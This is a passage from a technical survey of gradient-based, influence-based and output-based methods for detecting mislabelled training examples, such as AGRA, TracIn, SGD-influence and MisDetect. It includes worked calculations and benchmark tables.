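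Liu and colleagues predict this kind of opposition for wrong labels early in training, because changing the label reverses the error. But an unusual example with a correct label can also have a gradient that points against the majority. A gradient of (−1, 1), for example, has a cosine of −0.14 with the same batch, so the zero threshold would flag it.

Cosine similarity also discards information, because it ignores the gradient's length. In a two-class network, the size of the error affects only that length. At any given setting of the parameters, two examples can therefore have gradients in the same direction even if the network's prediction strongly contradicts one label and only weakly contradicts the other.

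### AGRA: comparing each example with a second batch

Sedova, Zellinger and Roth (2023), in *Learning with Noisy Labels by Adaptive Gradient-Based Outlier Removal*, use this comparison during training. Their method, AGRA, repeats five steps:

1. Take the next batch of training examples, the update batch.
2. Draw a comparison batch of the same size from the same noisy training set, and compute its combined gradient.
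3. Compute the gradient of each example in the update batch, and its cosine similarity with the combined gradient.
4. Drop every example whose similarity is zero or negative.
5. Update the parameters with the remaining examples.

AGRA leaves a dropped example out of only that step and evaluates it again in the next epoch. An optional version also tests an alternative label, such as "not spam", and adopts it if its similarity is positive and higher than the recorded label's. *Label Noise Reduction Without Assumptions* (Wei, 2020) describes an earlier, less drastic method that gives more weight to gradients that resemble others in the same batch. On CIFAR-10 with various noise rates, this method consistently improved on ordinary training.

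Sedova and colleagues tested AGRA on five text datasets and two image datasets. Simple rules, such as keyword searches, had labelled the texts. Where no rule applied, as with 59% of the examples in the SMS spam dataset, the researchers assigned a random class. For CIFAR-10, they flipped 20% of the labels, unevenly across pairs of classes. They always used logistic regression, a linear classifier, with weighted word counts as input for texts and features from an already trained network for images.

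The main baselines were ordinary training and two other ways of handling wrong labels. Cleanlab compares labels with the predictions of models that did not train on those examples, and CORES² filters examples during training. The last column of the table shows results from training on correct labels. Results for YouTube, TREC and CIFAR-10 are test accuracy in percent. The others are F1 scores, which combine the classifier's precision and recall.

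| Dataset | Noise rate | Ordinary training | Cleanlab | CORES² | AGRA | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (spam) | 18.8% | 87.4 | 91.3 | 88.8 | 93.9 | 94.8 |
| SMS (spam) | 31.9% | 71.7 | 80.6 | 85.8 | 87.7 | 95.4 |
| TREC (questions) | 48.2% | 58.7 | 60.9 | 61.8 | 63.6 | 89.5 |
| Yorùbá (topics) | 42.3% | 44.6 | 43.8 | 43.0 | 46.9 | 57.3 |
| Hausa (topics) | 50.6% | 39.7 | 40.3 | 51.2 | 46.2 | 78.5 |
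| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 82.4 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 83.6 | 83.6 |

AGRA beat ordinary training on every dataset, by an average of 7.3 points on the text datasets. It also raised the average AUC for diagnosing conditions from 82.7% to 83.9% on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with an unknown noise rate. The CIFAR-10 result is uninformative, because even perfect labels would have added only 1.2 points. The table shows the best of several AGRA settings for each dataset. With the standard loss and randomly drawn comparison batches, AGRA was slightly worse than ordinary training on CIFAR-10 (82.2%) and Yorùbá (44.3).

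Sedova and colleagues compared each of AGRA's decisions on the YouTube comments with manual labels. AGRA kept many wrong labels and dropped many correct ones, and in some cases it made more mistakes than correct decisions. Yet all its settings trained a better classifier than Cleanlab did, and in most cases a better one than the other baselines, so better classifiers do not prove that AGRA finds wrong labels.

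The AGRA paper concludes that a wrong label can be useful at some stages of training. Its example is a review that calls a film "by no means great" but is labelled "positive". An untrained model can still learn from it that "great" is usually a positive word, but the review becomes harmful once the model has learned about negation. This is plausible, but none of the paper's baselines drops random examples, so it is hard to judge how much AGRA's choice of examples helps. AGRA detected wrong labels poorly, at least on this dataset.

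### Batch size and class balance

The comparison gradient only estimates the average direction. If the average gradient has length 1 and individual gradients typically lie at a distance of 10 from it, the mean of M gradients differs from the average by about 10/√M, or 1.8 for a batch of 32 and 0.44 for a batch of 512. Its cosine with the true average direction is about 0.49 for the small batch and 0.91 for the large one. A correctly labelled example can therefore have a negative similarity to the small-batch gradient by chance.

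A small batch may also contain more wrong labels than correct ones. At a noise rate of 40%, this happens in about 17% of random batches of 10, compared with about 2% of batches of 100. Large batches can have the same problem within a class, since a batch of 128 from ten equally common classes has only about 13 examples of each class.

Class balance matters because correctly labelled examples of different classes can also oppose each other. In a linear classifier, each entry of the gradient is the product of an error and an input feature. The product of two examples' gradients therefore splits into two factors:

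g · g′ = (e · e′) × (x · x′)

Here e = p − y is the list of errors and x the list of features. Before training, when all C classes have the same probability, e · e′ is 1 − 1/C for two examples with the same label and −1/C for two with different labels. If a share q of the comparison batch has the same label as the example under test, the average of e · e′ is

q × (1 − 1/C) − (1 − q) × 1/C = q − 1/C

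Features that all inputs share therefore raise the similarity of examples from frequent classes and lower that of examples from rare ones. TREC has six classes, of which the most frequent makes up 56.6% of the training set and the rarest 1.0%, so q − 1/C is +0.40 for the most frequent class and −0.16 for the rarest. An example from the rarest class starts at a disadvantage even if its label is correct.

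Sedova and colleagues correct for this by drawing each comparison example with a probability inversely proportional to the size of its class. Each class then makes up about 1/C of the comparison examples, and the unwanted term disappears. With the standard loss, this raised AGRA's score from 79.0 to 87.7 on SMS and from 41.2 to 43.8 on Hausa. It made almost no difference on YouTube, where the classes are already fairly balanced, and lowered the score on Yorùbá from 44.3 to 43.5.

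They also left the bias parameters out of the comparison. A bias adds a constant to an output whatever the input is, so it acts like a feature that every example shares. For texts, where most word counts are zero, the biases strongly affected the similarities.

### Checkpoints around the early-stopping point

AGRA intervenes at every training step, whereas Hergert and Jelasity (2024) leave training unchanged in *Detecting Noisy Labels Using Early Stopped Models*. They save several checkpoints around the point where training would normally be stopped to avoid overfitting, and propose two detectors that use them.

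The simpler detector compares predictions with labels. Flagging every label that differs from a good model's prediction is an old idea, but researchers have not considered it competitive. Hergert and Jelasity improve it by applying the model to its own training set, where the early tendency to fit correct labels has a direct effect, and by combining several checkpoints, which makes the predictions less variable. The other detector uses the same checkpoints but classifies each example from the gradient of its loss.

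Neither detector requires a tuned threshold, extra examples or a model trained beforehand. This is a practical advantage because tuning a threshold usually requires some labels known to be correct. The detectors can avoid this tuning because, under the theory of opposing gradients, zero is a natural boundary between gradients that agree with the majority and gradients that oppose it.

Hergert and Jelasity found their detectors competitive with earlier methods, both for finding wrong labels and for training on the filtered data. The prediction-based detector was competitive too, so this result is not evidence that gradients are more informative than predictions. Their approach also depends on finding a suitable stopping point. Combining neighbouring checkpoints should reduce the harm from stopping slightly too early or late, but it cannot help if all the checkpoints come after memorisation.

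### LIMIT: predicting the gradient without the label

An older approach measures how well one can predict an example's gradient from its input alone. In *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020) observe that a network can fit a random label only by storing information about it. They show that with ten classes and 80% symmetric noise, a classifier that stores no information about the noise must disagree with at least 80% of its training labels on average. Storing one bit per example lowers this minimum to 40.5%.

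LIMIT trains the classifier on predicted gradients instead of the true ones. A second network receives the input and produces class probabilities r, which stand in for the label y. If p is the classifier's predicted class probabilities, the predicted gradient with respect to the classifier's raw outputs is p − r, and the actual gradient is p − y. The second network is trained to bring its predicted gradient closer to the actual one, with a penalty on large predicted gradients to discourage it from memorising labels itself.

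The distance between the two gradients serves as the detection score. The classifier's probabilities cancel, which leaves

‖(p − r) − (p − y)‖ = ‖y − r‖

If the second network gives "truck" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a truck and spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes, the distance is 0.11 for the label "truck" and 1.34 for the label "frog". This distance is the single-network EL2N score, computed from the second network, which trains under a penalty against memorisation. That penalty should keep the score useful for longer. The score should also share EL2N's main weakness, which is that a correct label gets a high score if the network fails to predict it.

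*On Information Captured by Neural Networks* (Harutyunyan, 2023) reports tests of LIMIT on MNIST with symmetric label noise and a small convolutional network. With 48,000 training images and half the labels wrong, LIMIT reached 99.0% accuracy on correctly labelled test images, against 97.2% for ordinary training. With 1,000 training images, LIMIT reached 88.2%, the best established method for noisy labels reached 79.8%, and ordinary training reached 71.8%.

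In a separate run with 80% of the labels wrong, a LIMIT classifier agreed with about 20% of its training labels, the share that was correct. Ordinary networks soon exceeded 20% agreement, even with standard measures against overfitting. This is good evidence that LIMIT reduces memorisation. Harutyunyan and colleagues also compared the distances of correct and wrong labels, and used the largest distances to pick out suspect images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Clothing1M. They conclude that the second network can detect incorrect or misleading labels. LIMIT requires a changed training procedure and a second network, whereas most other methods here can work with an ordinary run.

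### Gradient-weight alignment

*Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* replaces the comparison batch with the network's own weights. The alignment of an example is the cosine between the weights w and the negative gradient, which is the direction of a training step on that example:

alignment = cos(−∇ℓ(x, y), w)

The choice of reference comes from earlier theory, in which the weights of a network trained on perfectly separable data eventually keep growing in one direction and the training steps point along it. An example whose step points the opposite way conflicts with what the network has learned. The method uses only the last layer, which turns a list of features z into the raw outputs h₁, …, h_C.

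For that layer, the calculation reduces to something simple. Ignoring biases, the product of the negative gradient and the weights is

h_y − (p₁ × h₁ + … + p_C × h_C)

This is the raw output for the recorded label minus the probability-weighted average of the raw outputs for all classes, using the network's predicted probabilities. Suppose three classes have raw outputs of 4, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, and the weighted average is 3.79. The result is +0.21 if the recorded label is the first class and −2.79 if it is the second. When the network is confident in a class other than the recorded label, the weighted average is close to the highest raw output. The result is then close to the logit margin, which is the raw output for the recorded label minus the highest raw output for any other class. A gradient direction in the last layer can therefore carry much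 the same information as the outputs.

The researchers trained a small vision transformer and a small convolutional network from random parameters on CIFAR-10N, using human labels with noise rates of 9% and 17%. They found that nearly all images with negative alignment were mislabelled, and illustrated this with the lowest-scoring dogs and cars. That would mean high precision, but it doesn't show how many mislabelled images had positive alignment. With the official CIFAR-10 labels, the images with negative alignment were instead cluttered or visually difficult. Flagging every image with negative alignment is therefore not safe on a dataset with few errors, because most of the flagged images could be correctly labelled.

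Alignment may also help to choose the checkpoint. For each epoch, the researchers divided the mean alignment score of all training examples by a term that grows when a few examples have extreme scores. They stopped training where this ratio peaked. With 9% of the labels wrong, the transformer then reached 78.9% test accuracy, compared with 78.3% when they used a held-out tenth of the data to decide when to stop. With 17% wrong, the figures were 75.7% and 75.2%. These differences are small relative to the variation between runs, but the method did as well without setting any data aside.

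### The cost of per-example gradients

Ordinary training needs only the combined gradient of a batch, which standard software computes without forming a gradient for each example. Storing separate gradients takes much more memory. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so one gradient takes about 44 megabytes at four bytes per number. The gradients for a batch of 128 examples take 5.6 gigabytes, and those for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take 2.2 terabytes. AGRA also has to process the comparison batch, which roughly doubles the computation even before it computes individual gradients. GraNd averages over ten training runs, which also multiplies the computation.

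The most common shortcut is to use only the last layer's gradient. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this layer has 512 input features and ten outputs, so its gradient has 5,120 entries, not counting biases. Each entry is an output error times a feature, and an ordinary forward pass provides both. The cosine between two examples' gradients equals the cosine between their error vectors times the cosine between their feature vectors, so it can be computed without forming the gradients.

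Using only the last layer's gradient loses little information about the label, because the gradients of earlier layers depend on the label only through the error p − y. As Harutyunyan points out, they can therefore contain no more information about the label than the last layer's gradient. They also contain information about how the network processes the input, which could reveal conflicts that don't show in the final features. For alignment with the weights, however, including earlier layers made the estimate worse, because their gradients were less stable.

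On ImageNet, computing alignment for one image took about 3 million operations, compared with 4.6 billion for a forward pass through the transformer, and slowed training only from 1,867 to 1,861 images per second. EL2N also takes little compute at any one checkpoint, since it uses only the output probabilities.

Random projection is the usual alternative when the other layers matter. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random matrix to produce a much shorter list of k numbers, which can be used to estimate the original lengths and cosines. This saves storage, especially for methods that add up an example's self-influence (its estimated effect on its own loss) over several checkpoints, but it still requires computing the full gradient first. The estimated cosine has a typical error of about 1/√k, or 0.03 for k = 1,000. This error hardly affects a cosine of −0.8, but it can change the sign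 of one close to zero, and gradients with millions of entries are often nearly perpendicular.

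## Experiments on the path of the parameters

An example's gradient at a single checkpoint depends on what the network has learned by then. The parameter trajectory provides several checkpoints at which to compute the same example's gradient. It also records the learning rate at each step, which sets how far a gradient moved the parameters, and the order of the steps, which determines how later training changed the effect of that update.

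### TracIn

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues introduced TracIn, the best-known method of this kind, in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020). They define the influence of a training example z on another example z′ as the total drop in the loss on z′ during the steps that used z. If every step uses one example, the influences of all training examples on z′ add up to the total drop in its loss over training.

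A small gradient step on example z lowers the loss on example z′ by about η × ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′), where η is the learning rate. On MNIST, this estimate had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in loss at each step. Real training uses batches because training on one example at a time would be far too slow (*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, 2022). In a batch of b examples, TracIn counts only the part of the step that came from each example's own gradient, so it credits each example with 1/b of the product above.

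Applying this to every step would mean replaying the whole run. The practical version uses k saved checkpoints instead:

influence(z, z′) = η₁ × ∇ℓ₁(z) · ∇ℓ₁(z′) + … + η_k × ∇ℓ_k(z) · ∇ℓ_k(z′)

Here ∇ℓ₁ is the gradient at the first checkpoint and η₁ is the learning rate that led up to it. To look for wrong labels, Pruthi and colleagues set z′ equal to z, which gives the self-influence:

self-influence(z) = η₁ × ‖∇ℓ₁(z)‖² + … + η_k × ‖∇ℓ_k(z)‖²

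The score is the sum of an example's squared gradient lengths, weighted by the learning rate. A mislabelled example should score high because training on other examples does little to help the network fit its label, so its loss has to fall mainly through steps on the example itself.

For example, suppose the training set of a two-class network includes two pictures of class 1, one correctly labelled 1 and the other wrongly labelled 0. Suppose also that their output gradients have length 1 at all three checkpoints, so the length of each loss gradient equals the size of the error.

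| Checkpoint | Learning rate | Error, correct label | Error, wrong label | Contribution, correct label | Contribution, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.016 | 0.036 |
| Middle | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.081 |
| Late | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.000004 | 0.000004 |
| Self-influence | | | | 0.017 | 0.117 |

By the late checkpoint the network has memorised the wrong label, and the two gradients are equally long. The sums still differ by a factor of nearly seven because they include the earlier checkpoints. However, summing over checkpoints does not remove the difficulty with hard correct examples. A correctly labelled picture that the network learns late, with errors of −0.6, −0.7 and −0.02, would have a self-influence of 0.085.

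The same numbers also give the two pictures' influence on each other. If the product of their output gradients is 0.8 at each checkpoint, the mislabelled picture's influence on the correctly labelled one is −0.019 at the early checkpoint, −0.007 at the middle one and almost zero at the late one. The total is negative, so training steps on the mislabelled picture raised the loss on the other.

TracIn's sum does not depend on the order of the checkpoints, so an example whose gradient shrinks steadily can get the same score as one whose gradient grows and then drops sharply, although the second pattern is more typical of a wrong label.

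### Tests of self-influence on wrong labels

Pruthi and colleagues first trained a model on correct labels. They then changed 10% of the training labels, each to the incorrect class to which the model gave the highest probability. These errors probably resemble human mistakes more than random flips do.

A 56-layer network trained for 270 epochs on CIFAR-10 with the altered labels reached 99.6% training accuracy, so it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels. Its test accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 93.4% for training on the original labels. Ranking the training examples by self-influence, computed from the last layer's gradients at every 30th epoch, placed more than 80% of the wrong labels in the top 20%. Influence functions and representer points, two established methods that use only the finished model, placed less than half of them there.

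The top 20% is 10,000 images, of which just over 4,000 had wrong labels, so precision was just over 40%. The list also included about 13% of all correctly labelled images. It is useful for a person who checks the images by hand, as Pruthi and colleagues intended, but too imprecise for automatic deletion.

Using the last layer also limits what we can conclude about gradients from this experiment. The norm of that layer's gradient is the single-network EL2N score times the norm of the feature vector, so the good result could come mostly from combining predictions across nine checkpoints.

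Weighting the checkpoints equally gave similar results, which suggests that the learning rates contributed little to detection here. The choice of checkpoints mattered more. Among the top-ranked 10% of images, the checkpoint from epoch 30 found more mislabelled deer and frogs, while the one from epoch 150 found more mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learns different classes at different times. Pruthi and colleagues recommend taking checkpoints while the loss is falling steadily, with more of them where it falls fast. They advise against using checkpoints from the very start, when the loss fluctuates, and against relying on the final model, whose gradients are tiny.

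*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that using only selected checkpoints may make TracIn less accurate. On MNIST, where the network was small enough to follow every training step, Pruthi and colleagues found that the full version recovered wrong labels only slightly faster than the checkpoint version. The network reached only 89.9% training accuracy with 10% of the labels wrong, so it had probably memorised few of the wrong labels, and the comparison is weak evidence about runs that continue into memorisation.

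Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, compared self-influence with three other TracIn scores, which are based on each training example's influence on a validation set with correct labels. They used three image datasets and three tabular ones, and flagged as many examples as there were label errors. Self-influence was the most effective score for symmetric noise, and it worked well at noise rates above 10%. It is also the only one of the four that needs no correctly labelled examples.

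One of the other scores adds up an example's influence on all validation examples. An example that lowers the loss on one picture by 3 and raises it by 3 on another scores zero, the same as an example with no effect. Adding absolute values avoids this cancellation but does not distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones. Myrtakis and colleagues also criticise all four scores for ignoring how influence changes during training.

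### SGD-influence: following an effect through later steps

*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) defines an example's SGD-influence as the difference in parameters between the actual training run and a hypothetical run with the same starting parameters and batches, but without that example. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard training procedure of taking small steps on random batches. TracIn measures each step's effect only at the time of that step, while SGD-influence also tracks how later steps change the effect.

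Suppose that the example z appears once, at step s, in a batch of b examples. Right after that step, the parameters of the two runs differ by (η_s / b) × ∇ℓ_s(z). From then on both runs use identical batches, but their gradients differ slightly because their parameters do. The difference in gradients is about H times the difference in parameters, where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the batch's loss. Each later step therefore multiplies the parameter difference by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix. After T − 1 steps in total, the difference is approximately

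(I − η_{T−1} H_{T−1}) × … × (I − η_{s+1} H_{s+1}) × (η_s / b) × ∇ℓ_s(z)

If the example appears in several epochs, the effects of all its appearances add up.

With a single parameter, the Hessian is a number, the curvature of the loss. A learning rate of 0.1, a batch of 10 and a gradient of 2 give an initial difference of 0.02. If the curvature is 3, each later step multiplies the difference by 0.7, leaving 0.0006 after ten steps. If the curvature is −1, each later step multiplies it by 1.1 and it grows to 0.052 after ten steps, but TracIn would treat the two cases alike.

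Computing the product separately for every example would be slow, so Hara and colleagues work backwards from the end of the run. They start with u, the average gradient over the validation examples at the final parameters. At each step they add (η / b) × u · ∇ℓ(z) to the score of every example in that step's batch, then replace u with u − ηHu. One pass back through the run scores the whole training set. A negative score means removing the example should lower the validation loss.

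They checked these scores on training sets of 200 examples, small enough to retrain with each example left out in turn. For logistic regression, the estimated and true rankings agreed closely, with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation with a maximum of 1, between 0.93 and 0.95. For neural networks with only two layers of eight neurons, tau was between 0.45 and 0.75. Influence functions did worse on the same networks, at 0.27 to 0.54.

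Hara and colleagues then trained convolutional networks for 20 epochs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, removed the examples scored as most harmful and retrained. Removing 100 examples lowered the test error in 25 of 30 repetitions on MNIST and 26 of 30 on CIFAR-10. Removing examples at random or with two methods for finding unusual images did not significantly improve the results. The images scored as most harmful often had confusing shapes or backgrounds.

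This is good evidence that SGD-influence finds harmful examples, but a harmful example can have a correct label. The experiment had no planted wrong labels, so it gives no precision or recall for detecting them. The method also depends on 10,000 held-out examples. If their labels contain the same systematic errors as the training set, a mislabelled training example may seem helpful.

### Errors in trajectory-based estimates

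In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the error in SGD-influence's estimates. They left an example out of one training step, reran the rest of training, and compared the resulting change in validation loss with the estimate.

The largest correctable error came from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps. The formula for SGD-influence assumes plain SGD, but most modern models are trained with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares and uses them to choose a different step size for each parameter. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the method that also tracks these averages. For models trained with AdamW, the table gives the Spearman correlation between estimated and true influence, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

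| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for SGD | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
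| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Most of the remaining error came from treating the effect of a small change as linear, while rounding and other hardware effects were small. The error from this linear approximation grows with the number of steps after the change and with the learning rate, because larger steps leave the region where the approximation holds. Near the end of a run, the corrected method ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested.

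Deng and colleagues therefore advise matching the formula to the optimizer and estimating an example's effect only a few steps ahead. When they used influence to select half of each batch for training on MNIST, the best number of steps to look ahead rose as the learning rate fell, from 5 at a rate of 0.01 to 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

An error that multiplies all scores by the same factor doesn't affect the ranking of suspect examples, but the errors in the table change the order, since Spearman correlation depends only on order. After a run with AdamW at a high learning rate, a ranking by estimated harm to validation examples could be close to random. A moderate correlation may still be enough for detection, because swapping two correctly labelled examples in the ranking does not change the AUC.

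Self-influence from checkpoints should be less affected, because it does not follow an effect through later steps, where errors could build up. The optimizer could still change the order of examples. Two examples with the gradients (3, 0) and (0, 2) have squared gradient lengths of 9 and 4. If AdamW multiplies steps on the first parameter by 0.1 and leaves those on the second unchanged, the examples' effects on their own losses are roughly proportional to 0.9 and 4, and the order reverses. Deng and colleagues measured influence on validation examples instead of detection, so their experiments do not show how often this would hide a wrong label.

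### Further training from a finished model

The methods so far need information saved during training, which a person who downloads a finished model usually lacks. For this situation, *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes training the model a little further, once with the full training set and once without the example in question. The difference in test loss between the two resulting models shows how sensitive the model is to that example. Since this difference depends on the random order of the batches, the paper averages it over many orders.

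They tested whether this sensitivity reveals wrong labels on three two-class datasets. In each, they chose a small group of training examples for evaluation and flipped 20% of the labels in that group. After one epoch of further training, the AUC, averaged over 40 trials, was 0.758 on FICO (credit data), 0.627 on Folktables (predicting income from census data) and 0.995 on SST-2 (sentences from film reviews).

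Detection is nearly perfect on SST-2 but not far above chance on Folktables, so success depends heavily on the data and model. The 20% noise rate applies only to the evaluated group, which had about 50 to 100 examples in the main experiments, so the test does not show what happens when a fifth of all training labels are wrong.

Another limitation of starting from a finished model is that further training measures how the model responds to an example now, not how much the example contributed earlier. Wei, Padhi and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity may be hard to measure once a model has fitted an example completely. Models have usually fitted memorised wrong labels this way, and further training cannot recreate the earlier period when the gradients of those examples stood out.

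Further training takes too much compute for routine use. One run on SST-2 took about 12 minutes, so 50 examples with 40 batch orders each took about 400 GPU-hours, or 8 hours per example. At that rate, screening 50,000 examples would take 400,000 GPU-hours. The product of two gradients at the final checkpoint, which is TracIn with a single checkpoint, approximates further training with far less compute. On the tabular datasets, it matched further training well at first but less well as training went on. The match was much poorer for images and text.

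### Computing influence during a single run

Influence scores can also change from one training run to the next. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network twice on part of MNIST, changing only the order of the first two pictures of one class. The same picture received a high influence score when it appeared early and a much lower one when it appeared later. Both TracIn and influence functions were unstable in this way, so some of the top entries in a ranking from a single run may be there by chance.

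f-INE measures a training example's influence during a single training run. At each step, it computes the product of the target example's gradient and the gradient of a random batch. Some batches include the training example being tested and others don't, which gives two distributions of products. The influence is the distance between these distributions, measured in standard deviations. If including the example shifts the product only slightly compared with its normal variation, the influence is near zero. Small shifts can add up over a run, but the total grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, so a distance of 0.1 at each step can reach at most 1 after 100 steps.

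On MNIST with 20% of the labels wrong, f-INE found the mislabelled examples about as well as TracIn did. Its scores were much more consistent between runs, which is useful when deciding which examples to delete.

TracIn's self-influence can also be computed during training, because each checkpoint adds its own term to the sum. A program can update the scores at each checkpoint and then discard the gradients. The original form of SGD-influence can only be computed after training, because its backward pass starts from the final parameters. Deng and colleagues avoid this delay by estimating effects only a few steps ahead. In their experiments, selecting examples this way during training matched or beat selecting them after a complete run.

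The methods differ more in how much storage they need. Nine checkpoints of ResNet-18 take 0.4 gigabytes. SGD-influence requires saving the parameters at every step, which would take 3.4 terabytes for the 78,200 steps of a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. Hara and colleagues found that going back through only the last epoch worked about as well for removing harmful examples as going back through the whole run, which would reduce this to 17 gigabytes. *Data Cleansing for Deep Neural Networks with Storage-efficient Approximation of Influence Functions* (2021) cuts the storage further and also improves accuracy by removing harmful examples. For wrong labels, using only the last epoch is risky, since the network may have memorised them by then.

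| Method | Information to keep | Main extra computation | Usable during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn self-influence | A few checkpoints | One gradient per example at each checkpoint | Yes |
| SGD-influence | Parameters and batch at every step | A backward pass through the run | No |
| AdamW version with short look-ahead | Recent gradients and optimizer averages | About three times that of the SGD version | Yes |
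| f-INE | Gradient products from each step | Gradients of extra batches | Yes |
| Further training | Final model only | Many short training runs per example | No |

The AdamW version also needs a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of parameters. For ResNet-18, this matrix would have more than 300 trillion entries. Deng and colleagues avoid the problem in large models by following only a few hundred randomly chosen parameters and averaging over several such choices. For detecting wrong labels, self-influence needs far fewer computing resources and has more direct evidence behind it.

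## Comparisons with losses and predictions recorded at each epoch

Every training step starts with a forward pass, in which the network computes its outputs for the examples in the batch, so saving each example's loss and predicted probabilities once per epoch takes almost no extra computation. Gradient methods need more computation, so they are worth using only if they find wrong labels that these saved values don't reveal.

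### What the outputs reveal about the gradient

Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the network's predicted probability for the recorded label. The gradient of this loss with respect to the raw outputs is the error p − y, which is the only factor of the full gradient that depends on the label. This factor can be computed from recorded predictions, but they don't show how strongly the outputs respond to each parameter, or whether an example's gradient opposes those of other examples.

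With two classes, the loss, the length of p − y (the single-network EL2N score) and the logit margin all depend on p_y alone. A lower p_y makes the label more suspicious on all three, so they rank the examples identically at any one epoch. The benchmark by Pickler and colleagues included two datasets with two classes. At the last epoch, the loss and the margin both missed 13.57% of the wrong labels in the credit fraud dataset and 2.71% in the mushroom dataset.

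With more than two classes, the scores can disagree because the loss doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is spread across the other classes. The table compares two invented pictures of trucks in a ten-class problem. The margin's sign is reversed so that higher values are more suspicious on all three scores.

| Picture | Recorded label | Predicted probabilities | Loss | EL2N | Reversed margin |
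|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck with a wrong label | Automobile | Truck 0.6, automobile 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Unclear truck with a correct label | Truck | Truck 0.3, each other class 0.08 | 1.20 | 0.74 | −1.35 |

The loss is higher for the correct label, while EL2N and the reversed margin are higher for the wrong one. Cases like this are likely under pair-flip noise, because the network learns to give some probability to the partner class. The loss omits a useful part of the gradient, but the margin recovers it without computing gradients.

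### Scores from recorded outputs

The simplest score is the loss at a single epoch. Many training methods keep the examples with small losses. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks side by side, and each picks the low-loss examples in a batch for the other to train on. The user has to decide what share of the examples to discard. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) instead fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses after each epoch and treats the examples assigned to the high-loss curve as mislabelled.

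Predictions fluctuate during training, so a single epoch is an unreliable guide to whether a label is wrong. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore averages each example's logit margin over all epochs. A low or negative average, known as the AUM, suggests a wrong label.

The paper also proposes a way to choose the threshold. Before training, the user moves a random set of examples to an extra class that doesn't exist in the data. These examples have wrong labels, so their scores show how mislabelled examples score in that run. As George and colleagues point out, this assumes that the real wrong labels behave like the artificial ones. A picture of a truck labelled "automobile" may be much easier to fit than one labelled with a meaningless class.

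*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) averages the probability of the recorded label across epochs and calls this average confidence. It can rank examples differently from the mean loss. A label with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001 at three epochs has a mean loss of 2.37 and a confidence of 0.60. A label with a probability of 0.3 at every epoch has a mean loss of 1.20 and a confidence of 0.30. The first label looks worse than the second by mean loss because of one bad epoch, even though its confidence is higher.

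Like TracIn's sum over checkpoints, these averages ignore the order of the epochs. In *Learning from Training Dynamics*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2022) instead gave the whole curve to an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time. They trained it on curves from datasets with artificially flipped labels, where they knew which labels were wrong, and then applied it to other datasets without retraining. This avoids designing a score by hand. However, the LSTM learns to recognise artificial errors, and human errors may produce different curves.

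### MisDetect

Most of these methods score the examples while training on all of them, so the wrong labels keep affecting the network. Deng, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *MisDetect*, remove suspicious examples as training proceeds. Their method repeats these steps:

1. Train for three epochs and record the loss of every example.
2. Put examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation above the mean into a "dirty pool". Add those more than one standard deviation below the mean to a "clean pool", which grows from round to round.
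3. Train a model on the clean pool, and estimate how far its parameters would move if each example in the dirty pool joined the training data.
4. Mark a fixed number of examples with the largest estimated movement as mislabelled, and remove them from the training set.
5. Stop once the entropy of the losses has risen for three epochs in a row.

Entropy here measures how evenly the total loss is spread over the examples. If four examples each have a loss of 1, the entropy is log 4, or 1.39. Once the network has fitted three of them, the losses might be 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.7, which lowers the entropy to 0.43. If the network then memorises the fourth and all the losses are 0.1, the entropy returns to 1.39. A lasting rise therefore suggests that memorisation has started, and it can be detected without correct labels. On six datasets, the loop stopped after 11 to 21 epochs.

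Many examples are still unclassified at that point, so MisDetect trains a second classifier on the examples already marked as clean or mislabelled and uses it to classify the rest. The classifier's inputs include the features, label and early losses of each example and of its nearest neighbours.

Step 3 makes MisDetect a combination of output and gradient methods. The estimated movement of the parameters is

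‖H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x, y)‖ / N

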